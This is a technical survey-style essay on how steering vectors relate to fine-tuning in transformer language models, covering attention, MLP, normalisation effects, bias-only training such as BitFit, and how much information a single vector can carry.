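Ordinary fine-tuning changes weight matrices, and a changed matrix shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input. Two papers from 2026 connect such changes to steering, but their results are approximations. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, start from the gated MLP that most current models use:

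MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is the non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small shift Δh of the input changes the output by approximately

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh ]

Small changes to the three matrices change it by approximately

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ ΔW_g h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ΔW_u h ] + ΔW_d m

Both formulas drop second-order terms, which are products of two small changes. The brackets have the same form, except that the first formula has W_g Δh and W_u Δh where the second has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. Shifting the input can therefore imitate fine-tuning the first two matrices to the extent that a single Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. The required Δh generally varies with h. The last term of the second formula, ΔW_d m, has no counterpart in the first, and Adila and colleagues conclude that steering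 after the MLP can account for updates that steering before it cannot.

Their main method accordingly trains a small network to compute the shift from the current activation, and places it at the end of every block. Their theoretical target is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original activation, h_FT − h_base. Adding this difference reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly, by definition, but the difference is a new vector at every token. Adila and colleagues note that their link between weights and activations is local and may break down when the changes are large, whereas the theorem for biases holds for changes of any size.

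The site also matters more when the shift is a function of the activation. Adila and colleagues point out that a shift applied before the residual addition can depend only on the MLP's output, while one applied afterward can depend on the whole residual stream.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go further and turn a fine-tune into constant vectors. They take a LoRA update, multiply it by a strength s, and ask how the activation at some layer changes as s grows from zero. For an input x, the answer is

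h′(x, s) = h(x) + s D(x) + remainder

where D(x) is the derivative at s = 0. The bound on the remainder grows with s² and with the size of the second derivatives, so doubling the strength can quadruple the error.

D(x) still depends on the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over a dataset to obtain an ordinary steering vector. They use the mean because it is the constant vector with the smallest average squared error. They show that this error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q is an upper limit on how fast D changes with x.

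The theorem covers the special case in which a fine-tune changes only the output bias of one layer in a pre-norm model. Both errors are then zero at that layer. D(x) equals Δb for every input, so Q is zero, and the activation is exactly linear in s, so there is no remainder.

Averaging can lose most of a weight update's effect even when the linear approximation is exact. The matrix update from the discussion of missing biases shifted two tokens by v and another by −v, so the mean shift is v/3. Used as a steering vector, this mean moves the first two tokens only one third as far as the update did and moves the last token in the wrong direction, leaving eight ninths of the average squared shift unexplained. If a fine-tune raised some behaviour on half of its inputs and lowered it equally on the other half, the average shift could be zero, and the steering vector would then have no effect.

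The second half of *First-Order Steering* tries to reduce this loss by changing the combined fine-tune itself. When Kunda and colleagues combine several LoRA updates, they add correction matrices and choose their strengths with a penalty based partly on how much the shift varies across prompts. This makes the combined fine-tune more like a bias change, so that a constant vector can replace it, and they report that the resulting steering vectors are more accurate.

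For some behaviours, the average shift in activations reproduces much of a real fine-tune's effect, though how much has to be measured. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after supervised fine-tuning, at the answer position. The steering vector is the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original's, measured on prompts without misleading cues. Adding it to the original model at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model gave in to misleading cues from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of about the same length left the rate at 0.18. The researchers added the vector only at the answer position, so the edit is a bias plus a switch that restricts it to that position. Without the switch, the same bias would have changed how the model processed the whole prompt.

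## How a constant offset changes what later layers compute

The Spanish vector is the same whether the prompt ends with "dog" or "house", but the steered model has to answer "perro" to the first and "casa" to the second. If every operation after the steered layer were linear, the vector could contribute little to that choice. A linear map M gives M(h + v) = Mh + Mv, so steering would add the same scores Mv on every prompt, and "perro" would gain as much after "house" as after "dog". The right word could win only if the unsteered scores already ranked it above every other Spanish word.

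Adding the same vector v has different effects on different tokens because three of a transformer's operations are non-linear. Attention multiplies activations by each other and passes the products through a softmax, the MLP applies a non-linear function, and normalisation divides an activation by its own size.

### Attention

Suppose a researcher adds v to every token at the end of block l. To follow it into the attention sublayer of block l+1, leave out normalisation and position encoding for now. In a head with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the query at token i changes from q_i to q_i + W_Q v, and the key at token j changes from k_j to k_j + W_K v. The score for token i attending to token j is the product of the two:

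(q_i + W_Q v)·(k_j + W_K v) = q_i·k_j + W_Q v·k_j + q_i·W_K v + W_Q v·W_K v

The last two terms don't contain j, so they add the same number to all of token i's scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. A number added to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of that fraction by the same factor and cancels. The shift in the keys therefore has no effect, and the score that matters is

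q_i·k_j + W_Q v·k_j

Each token attends as before, except that keys pointing along W_Q v receive extra weight. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, express this as a change in the ratio between two attention weights. If A is the weight before steering, A′ the weight after, and n the size of the head, then for any two tokens j and m

A′_ij / A′_im = (A_ij / A_im) × exp( W_Q v·(k_j − k_m) / √n )

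If the exponent is 2 and the two tokens had equal weights, the ratio becomes e² ≈ 7.4, and the weights move from 50% each to 88% and 12%. If the first token started at 1%, the same exponent raises it to only 7%. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) make this point in *BEFT* using the derivative of the softmax, which is close to zero wherever attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

The query offset W_Q v is the same for all texts, but its effect depends on the keys in each text. The head copies more information from a token whose key matches the offset, but if all the keys match it about equally well, the attention weights hardly change.

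The offset also shifts each value vector by W_V v. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output shifts by W_V v too, as it would if the value bias had changed. The output matrix maps this shift to another fixed vector in the residual stream. After the attention sublayer, the residual stream therefore differs by the original offset, a second constant vector, and the effect of the changed attention weights, which depends on the text.

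Torop and colleagues separately tested adding vectors to the queries and to the values of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Query shifts could have coefficients three to eight times as large as value shifts before the models' replies degraded. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, query shifts did better in the multiple-choice version (84.4% against 79.0% for Llama), and value shifts did better when the model wrote its own answer (83.1% against 65.8%). Torop and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so extra attention can pick it out. Gemma showed the same pattern, although its two multiple-choice scores were less than one point apart. Query steering can also reduce general ability, which *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes to attention moving between tokens as a side effect.

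### Key biases and position encoding

The cancellation of the key term explains why BERT's key biases did not change at all during training in BitFit. When Ben-Zaken and colleagues compared the model's biases before and after training, the query biases and the MLP input biases b_up had changed most. A key bias adds the same number to all of a token's attention scores, so the loss doesn't depend on it and its gradient is zero. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already pointed out that a model can do without key biases.

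Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the effect of the key, query and value biases in a trained sentiment classifier by replacing them with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% when they replaced the key biases, but fell to 70.1% for the query biases and to 49.1%, about chance, for the value biases. Models fine-tuned with BitFit also summarised news articles equally well when the key biases were frozen, which cut the number of trained parameters by 11%.

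BERT and the models in those tests add position information to the token vectors at the input. Most recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score then contains a rotation R(j−i) that depends on the distance between the two tokens, and the terms with W_K v no longer cancel:

q_i·R(j−i) W_K v and W_Q v·R(j−i) W_K v

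For example, take a head with one pair of coordinates that rotates by one radian per token, and let q_i = (2, 0) and W_K v = (1, 0). The first term adds 2 to the score for token i, 1.08 to the score for the token before it, and −1.98 to the score for the token three places back. Without the rotation, it would add 2 to all three scores and cancel in the softmax.

The second term depends only on distance, so it gives the head a fixed preference for tokens at certain distances. 苏剑林 (2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, derived both terms for ordinary query and key biases, then trained a small language model with and without those biases. In the layer he plotted, the distance term was the largest part of the score and favoured nearby tokens. On texts eight times longer than those in training, the model predicted 39.6% of tokens correctly with the biases and 17.9% without them, though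 苏剑林 later added that these results on long texts were unstable.

A vector added to the keys after rotary encoding still cancels, but a key bias or residual-stream offset doesn't, because it is added before the rotation. The proofs in *DISCO* leave out rotary encoding, so their result that key shifts have no effect doesn't carry over to a residual-stream offset in Llama or Gemma.

Steering a single token also breaks the cancellation, because only that token's key then contains W_K v. If the token had 10% of a head's attention and its score rises by 2 relative to the others, its share grows to 45%. The key term can then have the largest effect in the head, although it has no effect when v is added at every position in a model without rotary encoding.

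### Thresholds in the MLP

In the MLP, v changes how easily each hidden unit switches on. A unit without gating computes φ(w·u + b), where w is its row of the first matrix, b is its entry of b_up, and φ is the non-linear function. Adding v to the stream changes this to

φ(w·u + b + w·v)

The number w·v is the same for every token. If φ is ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the shift lowers or raises the threshold that w·u has to pass before the unit outputs anything. With w·v = 1, three inputs give:

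| Before φ, unsteered | Before φ, steered | Output, unsteered | Output, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The unit multiplies its output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. Suppose this vector makes the word "perro" more likely, the first row is a prompt ending with "dog", and the second is a prompt ending with "house". Without steering, the unit outputs zero on both. With the shift of +1, it adds the "perro" vector after "dog" but still outputs zero after "house", even though v is the same in both cases. With a similar unit for "casa", the same offset would produce both translations.

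Most language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their units don't switch on at a sharp point, but the effect of a shift still depends on the unit's input before the shift. Gating also makes the effect vary from token to token. A gated unit computes φ(g) × m, where both g and m depend on the token. If v raises m by 1 and leaves g unchanged, the output changes by φ(g), which is large on some tokens and close to zero on others.

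*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that wide feedforward networks with random, frozen weights can, with high probability, approximate any function when only their hidden biases, which set each unit's threshold, are trained. The proof lets each threshold move independently, which a steering vector v can't do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 4,096 entries of v shift the thresholds of 14,336 units in the next MLP, so a vector that sets some thresholds to useful values also moves thousands of others.

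### Normalisation

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer receives N(h + v) instead of h + v. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, written r below, so a token with a large activation receives a smaller dose of v. Take v = (1, −1), with the gain set to 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream h | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
| N(h) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| h + v | (2, 0) | (11, 9) |
| N(h + v) | (1.41, 0) | (1.09, 0.90) |

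Before steering, the next sublayer received the same input for both tokens. Adding the same offset to both changes the second entry of that input about ten times as much for token 1 as for token 2. The effect also depends on the offset's direction, since adding (1, 1) to either token would have left the input unchanged.

Normalisation changes the results for attention. Each key contains W_K v divided by r(h_j + v), which differs between tokens, so the key term doesn't cancel exactly even without rotary encoding. A key bias still cancels exactly without rotary encoding, because the model adds it after the normalisation. The value term keeps its direction, but its size depends on which tokens the head attends to.

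As the steering coefficient α grows, N(h + αv) approaches the normalised v regardless of h, so the next sublayer receives nearly the same input for every token. This would help explain why Xu and colleagues found that strong steering makes text less coherent and less relevant to the prompt.

Normalisation can also make a layer a bad place to steer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 averaged about 21% on the mathematics benchmarks, while those at layers 22 and 25 averaged 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers traced the low scores to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

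### Steering at the last layer

A vector added after the last block can't reach any attention head or MLP. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix U remain, so with the gain absorbed into U, the scores for the next token are

(Uh + Uv) / r(h + v)

Uv contains one number per vocabulary token, and these numbers are the same on every text, so the vector raises or lowers the same tokens everywhere and only the divisor r varies. It can raise Spanish words as a group, but it can't raise "perro" more than "gato" after "dog" and do the reverse after "cat".

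The effect of a fixed preference on probabilities still varies with the text, and is greatest where the favoured token was already plausible. If v adds 3 to a token's score, a probability of 10% rises to 69%, while a probability of 0.01% rises to only 0.2%.

Sinii and colleagues found this pattern in the vector they trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used a logit lens, multiplying the vector by the output matrix without the final normalisation, to see which tokens it promotes. The best match was the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Over 1,000 prompts, the vector raised the probability of "To" most at the first token of the reply, even though they added the same offset at every position.

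Appending "To" to each prompt and running the model without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the vector's gain therefore came from starting the answer in a good way.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector helped less and matched no single token well; its highest similarity was 0.12, for variants of "Step" and "final". Appending "Step" to the prompt also improved the unsteered model, and worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later tokens because its effect isn't limited to the first one.

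### One block earlier, and further back

Moving the vector back by one block lets it act through one attention sublayer and one MLP. In Qwen, the vector for this position scored 36.9%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. It still made "To" more likely at the start, but it also made line breaks and Python comments more likely and replaced "solution" with "calculations" in some places.

Adding this vector after the attention sublayer kept a little over half of its gain. To find where the rest came from, Sinii and colleagues fed the vector into individual projections of the final block's attention heads. Feeding it into any single query or key projection made little difference, but feeding it into one head's value projection was enough to reach the full score. This is the effect of the W_V v term above. The head adds a fixed vector to the stream whatever it attends to, and the MLP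 then responds to that vector. The derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, but a vector they trained directly for the point after attention reached an equal score, which supports the derivation.

Llama again differed, in that no single projection or head accounted for the missing part, so several heads may have to act together. Tests on one head at a time can't detect such a joint effect. The same limitation applies to the conclusion that queries and keys play no part in Qwen.

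*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) avoids that limitation by holding the heads' attention scores at their unsteered values during generation. The vector controls refusal, and freezing the scores made little difference to its effect. Removing the vector's effect on the values, or its direct effect on the MLPs, changed the average attack success rate (how often harmful requests got past the model's refusals) by at least 45%. The vector's direct contribution to the values, excluding effects built up in earlier layers, accounted for 73% of the drop from freezing the values entirely. In both studies, most of the steering passes through fixed additions and the MLPs' response to them, and little through changes in attention. Query steering in *DISCO* shows that changes in attention can alter behaviour too, but the researchers chose a separate and much larger coefficient for the queries.

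When a fixed vector is added at an early layer, the shift it causes is only partly constant by the middle of the network, and the rest depends on the token. Sinii and colleagues measured this by comparing each token's shift with the average shift over the dataset. In Qwen, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added, declined over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the output.

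The shifts that reached later layers were nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained there, so the early vectors don't work by reproducing the later ones. By the end of the network, though, vectors from every layer except the last had produced similar average shifts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, compared with around 0.21 for the last-layer vector.

Offsets can also interfere with each other. In a separate evaluation of pairs in Qwen, the vectors for layers 22 and 26 scored 36.5% and 37.5% on their own, but only 17.4% together, close to the unsteered model's 14.3%. Both push the final activation in a similar direction, so together they may overshoot.

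### Mappings that a single vector fails to produce

Dong, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a single vector can handle only simple mappings. They study the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, which overwrite the activation at the last arrow of a prompt such as "big →". They conjecture that such a vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the ones in the prompt it came from.

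The argument starts from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Its prompts contain pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = Wx_i, and it has to apply the unknown matrix W to a new x. Earlier work had shown that the best single layer of this kind estimates W, up to a constant, as

W′ = y_1x_1ᵀ + y_2x_2ᵀ + … + y_nx_nᵀ

Each demonstration adds a rank-one matrix to the estimate, and the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie along a single direction. If a task vector replaces all the demonstrations with one blended pair (x*, y*), the estimate is y*x*ᵀ, and the prediction for any x is y*(x*·x), which is always a multiple of y*.

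A matrix of this kind can map x to y and y back to x in only two cases. All its outputs lie along one line, so x and y must both lie on that line, which means x = cy for some number c. Applying the matrix to both sides gives y = cx, so y = c²y. Therefore c is either 1, which makes the task copying, or −1, which makes it negation.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that mix a mapping with its reverse, such as a → A and B → b. The table gives the model's accuracy with the task vector in each direction and on the mixture, and its accuracy with ten ordinary demonstrations on the mixture.

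| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Vector, mixed | Demonstrations, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Present to past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Copying letters | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The letter task gives the clearest evidence. With the vector, the model produced the right letter but did not match its case to the prompt, while with ordinary demonstrations it made no errors. Translation and tense are harder to interpret because the model also did badly on the mixtures when given demonstrations. Copying fits the theory, and antonyms fit it if the model represents "sad" as roughly the negative of "happy".

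If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should help. To test this, Dong and colleagues took prompts that also contained demonstrations and overwrote each arrow with a different vector. On Llama-13B, this raised accuracy on the mixed tasks as predicted, but only slightly, from 60.4% to 61.8% with one demonstration and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four.

The rank limit depends on assumptions that don't hold for Llama. The model in the proof has linear attention and no MLPs, it solves random regression problems, and its weights follow a prescribed block structure. Dong and colleagues connect this model to Llama by showing that information flows between the tokens of a Llama prompt in a similar pattern. They took their test vectors from activations and used each one to overwrite the activation at a single token, so failure on the letter task doesn't rule out that another constant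 offset could succeed.

With an MLP, one offset can in fact switch on a mapping of higher rank. Let the stream be (x_1, x_2, s), where x_1 and x_2 are each 0 or 1 and s is normally 0. Let the MLP have two ReLU units,

n_1 = max(0, x_1 + s − 1) and n_2 = max(0, x_2 + s − 1)

and let it output (n_2, n_1). When s = 0, both units stay silent for every allowed input. Adding the constant vector (0, 0, 1) sets s to 1, and the output becomes (x_2, x_1). This maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) back to (1, 0), which no matrix of rank one can do. The offset contains nothing about the swap except the signal to turn it on, and the weights that carry it out have to be in the model already.

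## What bias-only training achieves

In the swap example, the offset only switched on a computation that the weights could already carry out. Researchers who train only biases suspect that the same is true of real models, because they think such a small update can only bring out abilities learned in pretraining. Their results are good enough to make this argument worth checking, especially since the same limit would apply to trained steering vectors.

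### BitFit

BitFit trains only a model's biases and a new classifier for each task. Ben-Zaken and colleagues tested it on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

On the validation sets, the larger BERT averaged 84.2 with BitFit and 84.1 with full fine-tuning, although BitFit trained only 0.08% of the parameters. The smaller BERT averaged 82.4 with BitFit and 82.3 with full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa, a BERT variant with a better training recipe, BitFit averaged slightly less than full fine-tuning, 84.6 against 85.3.

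On the larger BERT, BitFit and full fine-tuning nearly tied overall, but BitFit was ahead on all four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples and behind on every task with more than 60,000. On textual entailment, with 2,500 training examples, it scored 73.2 against 71.9 for full fine-tuning. On detecting duplicate questions, with 364,000, it scored 85.4 against 87.5. Ben-Zaken and colleagues then trained on growing portions of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. BitFit led at first, but full fine-tuning overtook it as the data grew. The researchers also found a smaller gap between training and test error with BitFit, so its lead on small datasets may come partly from overfitting less.

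The tie also depends on the baseline. Other researchers had reported 84.8 for full fine-tuning of the same model on the same validation sets. On the test sets, they had reported 81.5 to 81.8, while BitFit scored 80.9.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained other small sets of parameters in the smaller BERT to test whether biases are special. For every row below, they also trained a classifier.

| What is trained | Share of parameters | GLUE average |
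|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Query and MLP input biases | 0.04% | 81.1 |
| MLP input biases | 0.03% | 80.0 |
| Query biases | 0.01% | 76.6 |
| Random rows and columns of matrices | 0.09% | 79.5 |
| Random single parameters | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| Nothing else | 0% | 62.1 |

Training biases worked better than training random parameters on every task. But full fine-tuning improves on the frozen model by 20.2 points, and training individual parameters chosen at random improves on it by 16.4. Training almost any small set of a pretrained BERT's parameters therefore works well, and most of BitFit's success isn't specific to biases.

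### The biases that a steering vector can reach

Training only the query biases b_Q and the MLP input biases b_up, which had changed most during training, nearly matched training the full set of biases. A steering vector v can't set these biases freely, because it acts on queries and hidden units only through the shifts W_Q v and W_up v.

All these shifts come from the same vector v. In the smaller BERT, the 768 entries of v determine all 3,072 entries of W_up v, whereas BitFit trains each entry of b_up separately. We therefore can't infer from the rows for b_Q and b_up what a steering vector could achieve.

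Results from Huang and colleagues, who trained BERT's query, key and value biases separately, are closer to the steering case. With the least training data, training the value biases gave an average GLUE score of 64.5, compared with 57.8 for the query biases and 53.5 for the key biases, which cancel in BERT's attention. They conclude that the size of a bias's change is a poor guide to its usefulness. This doesn't contradict BitFit's table, which has no row for value biases.

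A value bias acts like an output bias, so training the value biases of every block in a pre-norm model amounts to training one constant offset per block, added just after attention.

Huang and colleagues trained only the value biases of OPT-6.7B, a pre-norm model from Meta, on eleven tasks with little training data. This beat LoRA on eight tasks, tied on one and lost narrowly on two, with a thirtieth of the trained parameters. Some of the wins reflect LoRA's difficulty with so little data more than the strength of the value biases. On a two-way test of word meaning, LoRA scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing, and the value biases scored 65.2%. LLaMA-2-7B has no biases, so they added value biases and came within about a point of LoRA on sentiment (94.9% against 95.6%) and on SQuAD (89.4% against 90.4%).

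### One trained vector per layer

Most of these tasks need only a label or a short answer. Sinii and colleagues tested whether constant offsets trained by reinforcement learning are also enough for long mathematical reasoning. Their layer-wise vectors add 0.0016% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model.

For each problem, the model writes a batch of answers. A correct final answer in the required format gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Full fine-tuning used the same procedure on all parameters. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, which range from standard test problems to competition questions.

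| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

In six of the seven models, the vectors scored within about one point of full fine-tuning or slightly above it. In the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered about 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training only the vectors also reduced the optimiser's memory, from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes for the 14-billion-parameter model.

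In a second set of runs, Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA on each layer's second MLP matrix. They trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and separately on MATH, a harder set.

| Model | GSM8K: full | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: LoRA | MATH: full | MATH: vectors | MATH: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
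| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

The vectors fell five to seven points short of full fine-tuning in several of these runs. Sinii and colleagues write that this gap exists because a single vector can't vary from token to token, and that LoRA always closes it. LoRA recovers most of the loss for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the claim fails for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, where LoRA is still three points short.

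The first set of runs also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. When Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DeepScaleR, a larger collection of problems, the model scored 70.8% on the same 500 MATH test problems, slightly more than it did after full fine-tuning on either dataset. So there are constant offsets with which this model solves about 70% of these problems, but the run on the MATH training set did not find them.

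### Exposing abilities or learning new ones

Ben-Zaken and colleagues read BitFit's success as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes capabilities from pretraining rather than teaching new ones. Sinii and colleagues adopt the "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify features already in the network but can't create new ones. They take their results as direct evidence for this assumption, because the vectors usually match full fine-tuning when the base model "knows" how to solve the task.

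But they don't separately measure what the base model knows. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.6% of the GSM8K problems before training and 73.8% with the vectors. If the first score doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability to solve them, then the only evidence that it had the ability is its success with the vectors, and the argument is circular.

For mathematics, some independent evidence suggests that part of the gain doesn't come from new ability. In the table of six benchmarks, the untrained models always chose the most likely token, while the trained ones sampled. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 24.8% when it always chooses the most likely token, but only about 14% when it samples. Training raises the sampled score by about 29 points, and changing the decoding method supplies about 10 of those without any training. Appending "To" to the prompt also raises the score, even though a single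 word can't teach the model new mathematics.

The training method also favours existing abilities. If every answer to a problem is wrong, each has a reward of 0 and the average is 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training can therefore only start from problems that the untrained model sometimes solves, though a low success rate is enough. With 64 answers per problem, the setting for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 0.6% success rate on every problem would give about a third of them at least one correct answer. Later answers come from the updated model, however, so many small updates could lead to solutions that the original model would almost never have written.

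In their follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. This suggests that the vectors depend on structure both models inherited from the same pretraining. Other transfers were weaker, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

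BitFit's frozen baseline, which trains only the classifier, scores 62.1. This rules out the classifier as the source of BitFit's success, but it doesn't show whether training the biases exposed an ability the model already had or created a new one, since the frozen model would fail in both cases.

### How small the updates are

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size of the update much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix only along a few of that matrix's main directions, by amounts that depend on a handful of trained numbers shared across the whole model. With 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.3% before fine-tuning and 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

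Thirteen numbers at 16 bits take up 26 bytes, which seems too little to contain a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that training only has to change the style, for instance by making answers longer. They limit their findings to mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

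This result depended on reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training on written solutions. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised training has to fit every detail of a written solution, including the many that don't matter for the answer. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer.

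But the argument from size doesn't automatically carry over to Sinii's vectors, which are also called small but take up about a quarter of a megabyte in Llama-3.1-8B. The rewards don't impose a tight limit either. In the follow-up study, each step uses 128 problems with 16 answers each, so the rewards supply at most 2,048 bits per step. Over a pass of 314 steps, that limit comes to about 80 kilobytes, far more than 26 bytes.

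### How much a single vector can hold

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested how much text one added vector can make a model write. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and sentences from books, news, film dialogue and Wikipedia. For each sentence, they trained a separate vector by gradient descent to make that sentence as likely as possible. They then had the model generate text from only a start token and the vector.

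When Subramani and colleagues added the vector after attention in layer 6 at every position, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, including sequences of up to 128 tokens. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so adding the vector there is exactly equivalent to changing one block's b_O. The later layers combine the fixed vector with the position and the preceding words to predict each next word. When they instead added the vector after the last layer, just before the output matrix, recovery fell to 6.7 BLEU, which measures overlap with the target on a scale from 0 to 100.

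The BLEU score also rose with the number of trainable dimensions. When the vector was confined to a random subspace of the stream, the score was 43 with 192 dimensions, 83 with 384 and 94 with 576.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that one offset is too small to carry anything new, because it concerns a constant offset in a pretrained model. But the method requires supervised training and a new vector for each sentence. The vectors also relied on GPT-2's knowledge of ordinary English, since recovery was lower when Subramani and colleagues shuffled the words of the book sentences, and lower still for random tokens.

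Larger models can store far more in one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a vector placed in front of the text as if it were the first token. Llama-3.1-8B could then reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens, predicting at least 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, which it can't have memorised in pretraining. For random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens.

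Kuratov and colleagues compare this with a simple upper bound. A vector with d entries of b bits each can pick out at most

d × b / log₂(vocabulary size)

tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, so at 16 bits the bound is about 3,860 tokens. On random text, the vector let the model predict 623 more tokens correctly on average than it could without it, about a sixth of the bound.

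A vector in front of the text isn't a constant offset, however. Later tokens can attend to it to different degrees, and what a head reads from it can change from one step to the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes trained prefixes as reweighting the original attention output and adding bias vectors that depend on the query. Kuratov's numbers therefore don't measure how much a constant offset in Llama can hold. In GPT-2, at least, the offset stored text better. Subramani and colleagues got a BLEU score of 100 with a single vector added in the middle of the network and 81.7 with one vector at the input. Even 50 vectors at the input didn't reach 100.

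Storing a text is also different from gaining an ability. The trained vector makes the model write one particular passage, whereas a mathematical skill requires different answers to different questions. This difference isn't always sharp, because a text can contain instructions. A capable model can play a newly invented game after reading its rules, and a vector that can store several hundred tokens might convey the same rules. In one sense, training such a vector only exposes the model's existing ability to follow rules, but the model couldn't play the game before training.

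### Learned biases in random networks

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* shows that training only the biases can be useful even in a network that was never pretrained, so biases can do more than expose abilities from pretraining. In the proof, a wide enough layer of random units contains some with nearly the weights that a trained network would need, and strongly negative biases switch off the rest. The proof uses enormous layers, but much smaller ones were enough in the experiments.

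In one experiment, researchers froze the weights of a network with a single layer of 32,000 hidden units at random values, then trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-recognition tasks, including handwritten digits and items of clothing. On most tasks, the network did about as well as one of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained. It was clearly worse only on a set of Japanese characters.

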